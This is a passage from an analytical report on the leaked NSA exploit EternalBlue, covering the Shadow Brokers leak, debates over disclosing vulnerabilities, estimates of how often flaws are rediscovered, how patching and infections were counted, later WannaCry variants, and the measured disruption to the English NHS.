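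The process still existed in September 2026, when *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), written with Jason Healey, called for changes to it because of an expected surge in flaws found with AI. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Most of these never enter the equities process. But if government hackers also find many more flaws with AI, officials who now discuss them individually will need a quicker method. The government has announced a separate AI-powered clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the official promises overblown but thought the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first.

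### The charge of stockpiling

Two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" vulnerabilities. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the theft of EternalBlue to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He called for an international "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to vendors instead of hoarding, selling or exploiting them.

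The missile comparison is too kind to the NSA because a stolen exploit can be harder to detect and contain than a stolen missile. A military can count its remaining missiles, and a thief can fire a stolen one only once. Someone who copies an exploit leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can share further copies worldwide. The comparison is also too harsh, because vulnerable software can be patched against an exploit, and a city has no equivalent protection against a Tomahawk.

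Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the Post that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". James Lewis, a former US official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that "hobbling the NSA won't make us any safer". Other countries' hackers would keep looking for flaws whatever the United States did. Microsoft had an obvious interest in talking more about the NSA's exploitation of its code than about the flaws in that code.

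Defenders of the NSA add that it reports the great majority of the flaws it finds. Keith Alexander, its director until 2014, put the share at about 90%, and his successor, Michael Rogers, put it at 91%. These percentages are not very reassuring, because they don't reflect how serious the unreported flaws are. If the agency reported nine trivial flaws and kept the one behind EternalBlue secret, it would still have reported 90%. The percentages also leave out how long the agency used a flaw before reporting it. The NSA eventually reported the EternalBlue flaw, so it could presumably count even that one as disclosed.

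Schneier proposed a compromise between Smith's position and Ledgett's. The government could keep a flaw secret for six months, or a year in exceptional circumstances, and would then have to report it. Under this rule, the NSA would have told Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited by early 2013. Microsoft supported Windows XP until April 2014, so even XP owners would probably have received a free patch about four years before WannaCry. The NSA would have lost at least four years of what its staff considered exceptional intelligence. Outsiders can't judge whether earlier disclosure would have been worth that loss without knowing what the intelligence was.

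### How often other people find the same flaw

The argument for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when nobody else is likely to discover it. NSA staff call such flaws NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". In 2017, two research teams tried to measure how common they are.

Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris searched more than 4,300 disclosed vulnerabilities in common software for those that more than one person had found independently. They concluded that others rediscover 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. They calculated that just under 6% of the underlying flaws became public each year through someone else's work.

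The difference grows in absolute terms over the time the NSA kept EternalBlue. If a flaw has the same chance *r* of rediscovery each year, the chance that someone else finds it within five years is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵.

| Yearly rate | Chance of rediscovery within five years |
|---|---|
| 6% (RAND, rounded up) | 27% |
| 15% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, lower figure) | 56% |
| 20% (Herr, Schneier and Morris, upper figure) | 67% |

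Neither rate is a good guide to EternalBlue. Herr, Schneier and Morris could study only flaws that at least one outsider had found and reported, which are probably easier to find than the average flaw in an intelligence agency's collection. People inside the NSA similarly objected to Schneier that the agency uses entire classes of vulnerability that outside researchers don't know about. The RAND sample is closer to a government stockpile, but Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if it became public. They would have counted a flaw as still secret if a foreign intelligence service had found it and kept quiet.

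In reply to the NSA's objection, Schneier said that the flaws in the Shadow Brokers' files were not consistently different from those that researchers find. Microsoft's list of 14 April gives him some support, since the company had fixed four of the flaws between 2008 and 2014, well before anyone stole the tools. Either someone else had found them or the NSA had reported them. But a flaw that survives for five years in a program as closely studied as Windows is presumably harder to find than most, so RAND's figure seems the better starting point for EternalBlue, and the NSA may have been reasonable to think that nobody else would find the flaw soon.

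People did most of the searching for vulnerabilities when the two teams collected their data. According to Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), AI is now measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find. Rediscovery will probably become more common too, but a large number of new flaws does not show that people are finding the ones governments hold.

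The Shadow Brokers published the NSA's own exploit rather than rediscovering the flaw themselves. An agency cannot use a rediscovery rate to estimate how likely such a leak is.

### Chinese groups that had the tools first

A rival can also learn an exploit by being attacked with it, as the former NSA employee had feared. Symantec reported in 2019 that this had probably happened before the Shadow Brokers' first post. A hacking group that Symantec calls Buckeye, and that others have linked to the Chinese government, had been using a version of DoublePulsar since at least March 2016. This was more than four months before the first post and a year before the Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar. Buckeye's first known targets were in Hong Kong and Belgium.

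Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own tool, Bemstour, rather than EternalBlue. Bemstour combined two Windows flaws. Two of the other leaked exploits, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, used the first flaw, which MS17-010 later fixed. Microsoft did not know about the second until Symantec reported it in 2018.

Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded an NSA attack and built its own version of the tools from what it captured. Theft from the NSA's servers seems less likely because Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar differed from the leaked one. Symantec also found no sign that the group had used FuzzBunch, the program from which NSA hackers launched their exploits, and a thief with the whole collection would probably have used more of it.

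Check Point Research described a similar case in 2021. APT31, another group linked to China, had a tool that Check Point named Jian, which gave an intruder already on a Windows computer full control of it. Jian exploited a flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2017, after the US defence company Lockheed Martin reported an attack that used it. Check Point found that Jian closely copied EpMe, an NSA exploit from 2013 that the Shadow Brokers later leaked. Researchers had previously assumed that APT31 discovered the flaw itself. APT31 had apparently built its copy in 2014 and used it from 2015. Check Point could not determine how APT31 obtained the original. The group might have captured it on a Chinese network or on a third party's network where both sides were spying, or stolen it by attacking the NSA's own equipment.

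Lockheed Martin reported the attack that used Jian, so the target may have been American. If so, a flaw that the NSA kept for use against foreigners was used against Americans while the agency still believed it was secret.

The two companies relied on comparisons of code, which are good evidence that the Chinese tools derive from the American ones but much weaker evidence of how the groups got them. If the companies are right, "nobody but us" had stopped being true of at least three NSA tools or flaws before August 2016. Even so, the general public was little affected. Buckeye and APT31 seem to have used their copies to spy on a small number of targets, and like the NSA they had reason to use them sparingly, because every use risked exposing the tool. Hospitals and shipping companies were in danger only after the Shadow Brokers gave similar tools to people who did not care about keeping them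 secret.

### Taking down posts and code

The code-sharing site GitHub removed the Shadow Brokers' original page within days of the first post in August 2016. Its rules did not allow people to auction stolen property. By then many people had downloaded the files, including a large encrypted archive that nobody outside the group could open. On 8 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published the password, so anyone with a copy of the archive could read it.

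Removal had even less chance of working after the release of 14 April. On the same day, emptywheel linked to a copy of the Windows tools on GitHub, sorted into folders. The group had also begun to repost its old messages on Steemit, a blogging site that stores its text on a public blockchain, so that no single company can erase it. GitHub could have deleted every copy on its own servers, but this would have only slightly hindered a few attackers who made little effort, and security companies were using the same files to learn how to detect the exploits. The people behind WannaCry and NotPetya could easily have found the files elsewhere.

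### Attempts to buy the tools

The Shadow Brokers' own auction could, in theory, have delivered the tools to a single buyer. Bidders had to send bitcoins in advance, losers would not get their money back, and the group promised to publish everything if the total reached one million bitcoins, worth more than $500 million at the time. By mid-October 2016 people had sent about two bitcoins (little more than $1,000). The group then tried crowdfunding, followed by direct sales, and in January 2017 it asked for 750 bitcoins, roughly $700,000, for the Windows tools. On the day it released them, it complained that nobody had been willing to pay it "for just to shutup and going away".

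The NSA could easily have afforded the January price, and WannaCry and NotPetya did far more than $700,000 of damage. But the Shadow Brokers could have kept a copy of the files. They had spent five months taunting the agency and may never have wanted the money. Buying the files might even have done harm if officials had trusted the sellers and so felt less pressure to get Microsoft to patch the flaw. Payment could have delayed the leak, which would have helped before Microsoft released the patch on 14 March, and would have helped more if the NSA had used the extra time to publicise the patch.

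In mid-May 2017, a few days after WannaCry struck, the Shadow Brokers announced a monthly subscription, which they compared to a wine club. Goodin reports that they claimed to have 75% of the NSA's arsenal and hinted at newer exploits for Windows 10. Security researchers Matthew Hickey and x0rz, a pseudonym, asked the public for $25,000 to buy the first month's files. They planned to study any new exploits and warn the companies affected. Critics objected to paying criminals, and the pair gave up within days after getting legal advice.

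This plan could not have helped with EternalBlue, and other subscribers would have received the same files on the same day. But it might have given software companies a head start on fixing flaws that nobody had yet published, so it was closer to adapting to the leak than containing it. Whether it would have been worth the money depends on whether the Shadow Brokers had anything serious left. They never publicly released another exploit that caused comparable harm.

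The US government later reportedly tried to buy the tools itself. In February 2018 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officers had spent months negotiating through intermediaries with a Russian who offered to return the stolen tools. He first asked for about $10 million, then lowered his price to $1 million. In September 2017 he received a first payment of $100,000 in cash in a Berlin hotel room. According to the newspaper, the NSA sent him coded messages through its official Twitter account to show that the buyers were genuine. He provided some files that the Shadow Brokers had already published, then mainly offered unverified material about President Trump. The Americans said they did not want that material and broke off the deal.

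The account relies on anonymous American and European officials and on documents the newspaper reviewed. The CIA called the claim that it had lost $100,000 "patently false". If the story is true, a purchase in September 2017 could not have undone a release from five months earlier. At most, the officers could have gained a list of what else the thieves had taken, so that the NSA would know which other companies to warn, but even a complete list from such a seller would have been hard to trust.

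### The prosecutions

The FBI arrested Harold Martin two weeks after the Shadow Brokers' first post. Former officials told the Post that his hoard included almost the NSA's entire library of hacking tools, and that the Shadow Brokers' tools were identical to ones in his possession. The tools would match if the group got its files from Martin, but also if he and the thief each copied the same library. Schneier (2017), in *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, thought the leak's contents suggested someone with a different kind of access, but conceded that Martin was the simplest explanation.

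Schneier also mentioned a second loss of NSA hacking tools, which the agency discovered in the summer of 2015. He was probably referring to the case of Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit who took secret material home between 2010 and 2015. Pho said he wanted to work in the evenings to improve his chances of promotion. He pleaded guilty in December 2017 to keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to five and a half years in prison. His home computer ran antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and American newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find NSA files on it. Kaspersky admitted that its software had collected some NSA code from a computer in 2014, but said it had deleted the files and given them to no one. Prosecutors did not accuse Pho of supplying the Shadow Brokers.

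The search for a source continued after the two arrests. The Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* describes how in April 2017 the Shadow Brokers publicly and correctly identified Jake Williams as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit. Williams, a security expert who had written about the group on his company's blog, had never disclosed this. The group evidently knew something about the agency's staff as well as its software, which gave investigators further reason to suspect an insider.

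Recovering Martin's hoard prevented anyone from stealing from it again, and prison sentences may discourage other employees from taking secrets home. But Martin's arrest and the seizure of his files did not stop the Shadow Brokers from releasing EternalBlue almost eight months later. If their copy came from his house, the NSA would have had to find the hoard before they did to prevent the leak. Pho took material home for about five years before the agency caught him, and Martin had been doing so for about two decades.

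## Scans and telemetry of patching and infection

Once the tools were public, the harm they could do depended on how many unpatched computers attackers could reach. Nobody has an exact count for 12 May 2017, but security companies made partial ones. Some sent queries across the internet and noted which machines replied. Others used telemetry, the reports that security software sends back to its maker, or logged the worm's connections to Marcus Hutchins's sinkhole. News reports often described all of these counts as numbers of "infected computers", even when a company had counted something different.

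### Who had installed the patch

Some of the best data on patching come from Qualys, which scans its customers' networks for known flaws. Cisco used these data in its 2018 Annual Cybersecurity Report. Detections of the MS17-010 flaw jumped in mid-March 2017, when customers first looked for it, and then fell gradually as they patched. Detections nearly doubled in the days after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue on 14 April. Widespread patching began only after WannaCry struck.

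Qualys could detect more vulnerable machines in April because it had a new check, which used part of the leaked exploit's code to test machines remotely, including those running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. The increase in detections does not mean that more machines had become vulnerable, since releasing an exploit cannot undo a patch. Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched computers in March, and its scanner can examine only 400 of them. In April it patches 100 and gets a scanner that can examine all of the remaining 900. Its detections rise from 400 to 900, even though 100 fewer computers are vulnerable.

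Qualys concluded from the delay in patching that many organisations need a major event to make them patch, and that even an exploit in active use is not enough. Its customers were paying it to look for unpatched machines, so other organisations were probably slower still. Qualys counted the flaws it found but did not report what share of machines had the patch, so a majority may already have installed it. Its data therefore don't support its claim that WannaCry would have been a minor event if a majority of organisations had patched in time.

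iTnews' *Windows 7 machines most impacted by WannaCrypt* cites a survey by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that it takes three months for at least half of organisations to install a major security patch. WannaCry arrived after 59 days, so if MS17-010 was typical, fewer than half had finished. This is only a rough guide, because an organisation that has patched 97% of its computers is much better protected against WannaCry than one that has not started.

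### How many machines were open to the internet

Estimates of how many computers accepted SMB connections from the internet range from about 1 million to 5.5 million, largely because the scans measured different things. On 18 April, the security group Below0Day found 5.5 million addresses with port 445 open, the port that SMB normally uses. An open port shows only that something at the address accepts connections. In mid-May, Rapid7, a security company that regularly scans the whole internet, found just over 1 million devices offering SMB on that port. More than 800,000 of them ran Windows. Many of the rest ran Samba, a program that lets other operating systems share files with Windows and that EternalBlue cannot attack.

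Rapid7 did not test which of these machines lacked the patch, but it cited other researchers' estimate of up to 30%, or about 240,000 machines. A month after WannaCry, the company behind Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, did its own count. Its *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* reports at least 91,081 unpatched machines, out of 2.3 million SMB services of all kinds. Many owners had presumably patched or closed the port by then, but part of the drop may come from differences between the scans. Some network owners ask scanning companies to leave them out, and some internet providers block port 445, so scanners in different places can get different results on the same day.

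None of these scans could reach computers behind firewalls, which WannaCry attacked once it was inside a network. Dahlberg warned in *Understanding the Effects of DoublePulsar & WannaCry Across Industries* that a company could patch the few machines that faced the internet and leave all its office computers unpatched. Such a company would look safe in a scan.

Administrators could scan their own networks with a free tool called Eternal Blues, and the results gave a partial view of patching inside those networks. By 12 July 2017 they had scanned over 8 million addresses and found about 50,000 vulnerable machines, according to SecurityWeek. That is less than 1% of the addresses, but most addresses in an office network have no computer attached. The tool's author, Elad Erez, reported that one in nine of the computers it found was vulnerable, two months after WannaCry. His sample was not random.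 Worried administrators may have been more likely to use the tool, but so may careful ones, such as those who ran it on about 10,000 computers and found the only two that still needed the patch.

### DoublePulsar before WannaCry

DoublePulsar responds to any remote query that checks whether it is installed, so in the four weeks between the leak and WannaCry, researchers could look for infected machines without breaking into them. Below0Day ran a detection script from the security company Countercept on each address in its list of those with port 445 open. Silicon UK reports that the Swiss company BinaryEdge did the same.

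| Date in 2017 | Who counted | Machines with DoublePulsar |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 April | Dan Tentler, using Shodan | 15,196 |
| By 21 April | Robert Graham | about 41,000 |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 April | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 24 April | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |
| 26 April | BinaryEdge | more than 344,000 |
| Mid-June | Shodan | 16,206 |

Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017) describes the group's own two scans, and The Register (2017) reported scans by the security researchers Tentler and Graham. On 21 April, BinaryEdge used the same script as Below0Day and found nearly twice as many infections. BinaryEdge may have scanned a few hours later, while the number was rising, but this could explain at most half of the difference, because its count grew by only about 25,000 a day over the following weekend. IBTimes UK's *NSA DoublePulsar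 malware leaked by Showdow Brokers may have infected upto 100,000* noted that Microsoft doubted the early counts.

The widely repeated figure of more than 200,000 infections was partly an estimate. The highest count in CyberScoop's *Leaked NSA tools, now infecting over 200,000 machines, will be weaponized* was BinaryEdge's 183,107. Tentler, whose company was offering to help victims clean up, thought the true number was between 200,000 and 300,000 because scans miss some machines. BinaryEdge's next count was above 300,000.

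Check Point's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) reported more than 400,000 DoublePulsar infections in about 150 countries before WannaCry, but did not explain who had counted them or how. The figure may be a running total. DoublePulsar exists only in memory and disappears when the computer restarts, so a scan finds only the machines infected at that moment. If attackers infected 10,000 new machines a day and each stayed infected for five days, a scan on day 30 would find about 50,000, but the total infected by then would be 300,000.

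This would not explain why BinaryEdge and Shodan disagreed about the trend. Shodan counted about 100,000 infections at first, then recorded a slow decline and a steep drop when WannaCry appeared. BinaryEdge's count more than tripled in five days. Its last figure, about 400,000, is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that up to 240,000 exposed Windows machines were vulnerable in mid-May, unless many owners had patched in the preceding weeks, and the Qualys data do not suggest that they had. An infection count of around 100,000 in late April seems reasonable, but the 400,000 figure should not be treated as a measurement.

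Even by the lowest counts, attackers began using the leaked tools at scale within a week of the release, when owners had already had a month to patch. The researcher Kevin Beaumont set up a honeypot, a vulnerable machine used as bait, and someone infected it within 15 minutes. Check Point saw a first large wave of attacks on its customers on 21 April, three weeks before WannaCry. Some owners may have escaped these intruders or WannaCry by luck.

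### Windows 7, not Windows XP

Of the WannaCry attacks that the security company Kaspersky's software blocked, 98.4% were on computers running Windows 7, according to Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*. Mackenzie gives a similar figure, more than 97%, for detections during the outbreak. Early news coverage had blamed WannaCry's success on Windows XP, which the NHS still used on some machines. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, knew of fewer than a dozen cases on XP, and thought most of those were researchers infecting their own machines.

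Kaspersky counted failed attacks on computers running its software, so its percentages may not match those for actual infections. But Windows 7 was also the most common version in data from BitSight, a company that rates other companies' security. BitSight estimated that, of 160,000 internet-connected computers hit by WannaCry, 67% ran Windows 7 and 15% ran Windows 10. The exploit in WannaCry did not work on Windows 10, so people may have run the program by hand on those computers, or BitSight may have misidentified some machines that shared an internet address with others.

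The popularity of Windows 7 explains only part of this. About 53% of Windows computers ran it at the time, and 8% ran XP. If XP had been equally easy to infect, about one XP machine would have been infected for every seven Windows 7 machines.

Laboratory tests explain why so few XP machines were infected. Researchers at Kryptos Logic, where Hutchins worked, put several unpatched computers on a network with an infected server. According to the company's *WannaCry*, the worm infected a Windows 7 machine after several attempts. It infected neither of the two XP versions tested, though one crashed at random. The researchers then installed DoublePulsar on the XP machines in advance, which should have made infection easier, but both kept crashing and restarting. WannaCry could encrypt files on XP only if someone ran it there directly.

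Microsoft still supported Windows 7, so most victims could have installed the patch for free at any time in the previous 59 days, and their main problem was that they had not. The emergency patch for XP on 13 May probably prevented few WannaCry infections, but it may have prevented crashes, and Raiu thought Microsoft was worried that someone would adapt the exploit to work on XP. Infection counts leave out computers that only crashed, though a hospital computer that keeps restarting is of little use even if its files are intact.

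### What the sinkhole counted

When Hutchins registered the kill switch domain, he also created the largest source of data on WannaCry. Each copy of the worm contacted the domain when it started, and his sinkhole recorded the connection. A connection could come from a computer that the worm had just reached, or from one that was infected before the domain went live and had since restarted.

Thousands of people also visited the domain in a web browser after news sites linked to it. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) reports that these visits had inflated the public infection map, and gives 416,989 as the total without them on the morning of 19 May. Hutchins called the items counted "connections", but he probably meant distinct internet addresses, since some addresses sent tens of thousands of calls a day.

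After about two weeks, Kryptos Logic had filtered out what it could of the browser visits and several deliberate attempts to overload the sinkhole, leaving about 727,000 IP addresses that probably belonged to WannaCry victims. It estimated that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before the kill switch was activated, then reached another 2 to 3 million without encrypting their files.

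The number of addresses in the sinkhole's records can be lower or higher than the number of infected computers. The machines in an office usually share one public address, so an office with 500 infected computers may appear as a single victim. But many internet providers change their customers' addresses regularly, so one infected home laptop could appear under five addresses in two weeks. Kryptos Logic noted that these changes are common in India and can make a country look more infected than it is.

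Kryptos Logic estimated the number of infected computers from how often each IP address contacted WannaCry's kill-switch domain. WannaCry should contact the domain once when it infects a computer and again each time the computer restarts. The company assumed that each infected computer would make one to three of these contacts a day, so an address that made 300 in a day had 100 to 300 infected computers behind it.

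A copy stopped by the kill switch does not install itself, so a nearby infected machine that is still spreading the worm can exploit the same unpatched computer repeatedly. Each attempt produces another call. The 300 calls might then come from ten computers, each exploited 30 times. Kryptos Logic included these repeats in its estimate of 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". It listed its assumptions but did not show how it had used them to reach its figure of 2 to 3 million computers.

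One organisation in Kryptos Logic's data shows how uncertain estimates of infections were. It had no infections in the first 72 hours, then a single one on 18 May, and by 25 May its network had made nearly 150,000 calls. From this, Kryptos Logic inferred that at least 15,000 computers were infected, and in theory as many as 150,000.

The estimate of 2 to 3 million amounts to three or four computers per address. That is plausible, given how many of the victims were companies, but Kryptos Logic's word for it, "conservative", seems too strong. The company also had some reason to favor a high number, since its own employee had activated the kill switch.

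Even if many of the 727,000 addresses were duplicates and none had more than one computer behind it, WannaCry would still have exploited several hundred thousand computers without encrypting anything. There were still unpatched machines left to infect when Hutchins stopped it. Some owners may never have noticed. Two weeks later, Kryptos Logic still saw thousands of companies that had taken no precautions, and suspected that they felt no urgency because they saw no damage.

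The sinkhole data are a much poorer guide to the computers that WannaCry did encrypt. The sinkhole did not exist during the first seven hours of the attack, so it could record computers encrypted in that period only if they later restarted and contacted the domain. It also missed computers that could not reach the domain, including many on networks with proxies.

Kryptos Logic thinks that the figure of 200,000 WannaCry victims, reported in newspapers around the world, probably came from a summary of its own sinkhole data. If so, the count may consist largely of addresses where the kill switch had worked.

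### Altered copies of WannaCry

Other people soon modified WannaCry to get around the kill switch. Some changed the domain it checked, but researchers quickly registered the new domains, and these versions hardly spread. Others removed the check.

In the last three months of 2018, Sophos recorded 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers with WannaCry. Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions of the file among them. The original appeared only 40 times, few enough that those attempts could have come from people testing it. Sophos obtained 2,725 of the versions, which accounted for nearly 98% of the attempts. All 2,725 bypassed the kill switch, so they could spread even where its domain was reachable.

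In every copy Sophos examined, the compressed archive containing WannaCry's encryption component was corrupt, so the worm could spread but could not encrypt files or leave a ransom note. The most common version, which caused 29% of the attempts, had existed since at least 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak began, when someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files.

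The broken versions probably lasted because they did too little for owners to notice. Owners clean or replace a computer whose files have been encrypted, but one with a broken copy seems to work normally and can go on attacking others for years. The broken copy also gives some protection against the original WannaCry, which skips machines that already have a copy. Mackenzie compares this to an unwanted vaccine and warns that any computer in this state is open to many worse attacks.

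Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports that in 2019 the company's software detected WannaCry more often than all other ransomware combined. If those copies resembled the ones Sophos examined, most could not have encrypted anything.

The same doubt applies to a claim by Jamie Hankins, Hutchins's colleague, that the kill switch prevented about 60 million "ransomware detonations" in June 2019 alone. Some altered versions still contact the domain but ignore the reply. The sinkhole would record their requests, even though it had not stopped those versions and they had no working ransomware.

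Anyone with modest skill could have removed the kill switch and left the archive intact. Mackenzie found that people had made the changes by editing the compiled program, without needing its source code. Partly by luck, no version with an intact archive and no kill switch became common.

### Other attackers and the machines still exposed

Within a week of WannaCry, another worm, EternalRocks, was using more of the NSA's tools. *Newly Found Malware Uses 7 NSA Hacking Tools, Where WannaCry Uses 2* (The Hacker News, 2017) reports that EternalRocks used seven, compared with WannaCry's two, and that Miroslav Stampar, a researcher on the Croatian government's computer emergency team, discovered it. The worm took control of computers so that its owner could attack them later, but did not encrypt or destroy anything.

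Bad Rabbit, ransomware that struck mainly Russia and Ukraine in October 2017, was more destructive. Schick (2019) lists it with WannaCry and NotPetya among attacks that used the EternalBlue flaw, but it used EternalRomance, which MS17-010 also protected against.

Many later attackers wanted computing power more than ransom, and used EternalBlue to install programs that generate cryptocurrency, which earn more if the machine's owner doesn't notice them. One network of such machines, Smominru, infected more than 4,900 organisations' networks in one month, according to Akamai, and 85% of the infected machines ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008. In 2020 a developer at Rapid7 also updated Metasploit, a legitimate testing toolkit, so that it could communicate with DoublePulsar through Windows' remote desktop service, as Rapid7's *DOUBLEPULSAR over RDP* (2020) notes.

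Companies disagreed about whether such attacks were becoming more common. SecurityWeek reports that the antivirus company ESET saw more attempts to use EternalBlue in April 2018 than at any point in 2017, and another steep rise in 2019. But Rapid7 (2019) found that attacks on its SMB honeypots had been falling since January 2019. Both could be right, because ESET's software runs on customers' computers, including those inside private networks, while the honeypots attract only attackers who scan the open internet.

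Attack attempts are a poor measure of how many machines remain vulnerable, because one infected computer can make thousands of attempts. *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) relays news reports from the second anniversary of WannaCry that put the number of vulnerable machines at 1 million to 1.7 million. The lower figure came from Shodan, but Verdict describes it as a count of machines that still used the first version of SMB, and a computer that uses that version can still have the patch. In June 2017, 96% of the SMB services that Shodan found supported the first version, but only about 4% were vulnerable to EternalBlue.

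ITPro's *Over two-thirds of companies still run software with WannaCry flaw* has the same problem. The security company ExtraHop found in early 2021 that 88% of its customers still had at least one device using the old version of SMB, but those devices may all have been patched. The finding does show that administrators were slow to switch off a protocol they had little reason to keep, even inside networks that internet scans cannot reach.

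The most recent direct count of exposed machines appears to be from July 2022. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, used Shodan to find 5,565 still-vulnerable machines on the internet, about 94% fewer than Shodan had counted in June 2017. Some were honeypots, and he had no easy way of telling how many. Owners had probably replaced many of the machines that dropped out of the count after 2017 without ever patching them.

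In 2017 Beaumont predicted that attackers would still be using the leaked tools a decade later, and data from 2026 suggest he was nearly right. TXOne Networks' *TXOne Honeypot Report* (2026) records 131,772 attempts between January and June to exploit an information-leaking flaw that MS17-010 fixed, more than for any other flaw but one. EternalBlue uses a different MS17-010 flaw to take control of computers. The attempts show that automated attacks on unpatched SMB continue, but not how many real computers are still vulnerable to them.

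## Damage reported by victims and measured by economists

Infection counts are a poor guide to damage because the harm depends on what each computer is used for. Encrypting a spare laptop does little harm, but encrypting the computer attached to a hospital scanner may do a lot. The best evidence on WannaCry's damage comes from the English health service, which had to account for it to Parliament. The best evidence on NotPetya's damage comes from large listed companies, which had to tell their shareholders about serious losses. Victims with no such duty, including most of those in Ukraine, published much less.

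### WannaCry in the English health service

In 2017, the National Health Service (NHS) in England ran its hospitals, ambulances and mental health services through 236 local organisations called trusts. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018), an official audit for Parliament, found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of them. It locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, though some had a few infected machines. Some of the 46 had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. Others shared records or systems with an infected trust that had shut down. WannaCry also locked staff out of devices at 595 GP practices and eight other organisations.

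Staff at the infected trusts could not open patients' records or send out test results, and many went back to pen and paper. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS's total, and hospitals disconnected an unknown number of others to protect them. Five hospitals, including the Royal London, one of the capital's main trauma centres, sent some emergency patients elsewhere. Two were still doing so on Tuesday 16 May. GP practices had some luck, because the attack began on a Friday and most close at weekends. By Sunday evening, 44% had installed the necessary patches.

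The best-known figure for the harm to patients is 19,494 cancelled appointments, almost two-thirds of which were estimated. NHS England counted 6,912 cancellations between 12 and 18 May, including at least 139 urgent referrals for suspected cancer. This count left out follow-up outpatient appointments, which NHS England estimated from the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. It decided not to collect the true number. Nobody counted cancelled GP appointments or diverted ambulances.

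NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install the MS17-010 patch. But it could not compel them to do so, and no national body had a formal way to check whether they had. NHS England set one up on the day of the attack, when it asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch.

NHS Digital had also inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts before WannaCry, and none had passed. These failures, often cited as the reason the NHS did so badly, cannot explain why some trusts were infected and others were not, since about six in seven trusts avoided being locked out and some of those must have been among the 88. The health regulator's ratings of trusts' leadership had no clear relationship with infection either. Larger trusts were more likely to be infected, and 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed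 more staff than the median trust. A large trust has more computers that may be left unpatched, and trusts that have merged may run many versions of Windows.

As elsewhere, most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 without the patch. More than 90% of NHS devices used Windows 7, and about 5% still used Windows XP. NHS Digital told the auditors that trusts could have protected themselves without the patch by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet. WannaCry also spread through N3, the broadband network that connected NHS sites, so a trust presumably needed to block SMB connections from N3 too. Blocking these connections was a much smaller job than patching thousands of machines, and it didn't risk disrupting the software on a scanner.

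Wheeler and Alderdice interviewed people who had worked on the NHS response, and report in *Cyber Collateral* that hospitals had put off patching because an update might stop critical systems from working together. Manufacturers maintained much of the medical equipment that ran Windows XP, and trusts could not update it themselves. Trusts could have isolated it from the rest of the network, but staff would then have had to carry results by hand.

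The interviews also suggest that disconnecting from the internet did some harm. Daniel Card, a security researcher who helped with the response, said that a central NHS directive to disconnect left hospital computers unable to reach the kill switch domain. He and others explained this, but nobody would change the directive. Another interviewee's hospital stayed offline with the worm still active inside it because managers would not let staff reconnect. A team at a hospital with no infections still worked through the weekend to visit every machine.

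The interviewees were recalling events from almost four years earlier, several of them anonymously, and they were angry with the people above them. Some said they had received no help from NHS Digital. They could be right, even though the National Audit Office found that the national bodies emailed every trust on 14 May. It also found that the emails did not always arrive, partly because so many trusts had switched off their email.

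### What the attack cost the NHS

Routine hospital records can be used to measure the disruption without relying on what trusts chose to report. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used national data on admissions, outpatient appointments and emergency visits from April to June 2017. They measured how much activity at the infected trusts changed in the week from 12 May, and subtracted the change at uninfected trusts over the same days to remove the effect of anything else that made the week quieter at all hospitals. They also allowed for weekends, bank holidays and lasting differences between hospitals.

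Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients than expected, or 13 fewer per trust per day. Planned admissions fell by 9% and emergency admissions by 4%. Each infected trust also cancelled about 60 more outpatient appointments a day than expected, or roughly 13,500 across all infected trusts over the week. This is compatible with NHS England's higher figure of 19,494, which also includes cancelled operations and trusts that were disrupted but not infected.

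Hospitals across England cancelled about 164,000 outpatient appointments in the week before WannaCry, 176,000 in the week of the attack and 163,000 in the week after. The attack therefore added about 7% to the national total. Total hospital activity did not fall significantly, so the health service as a whole kept working despite the cancellations.

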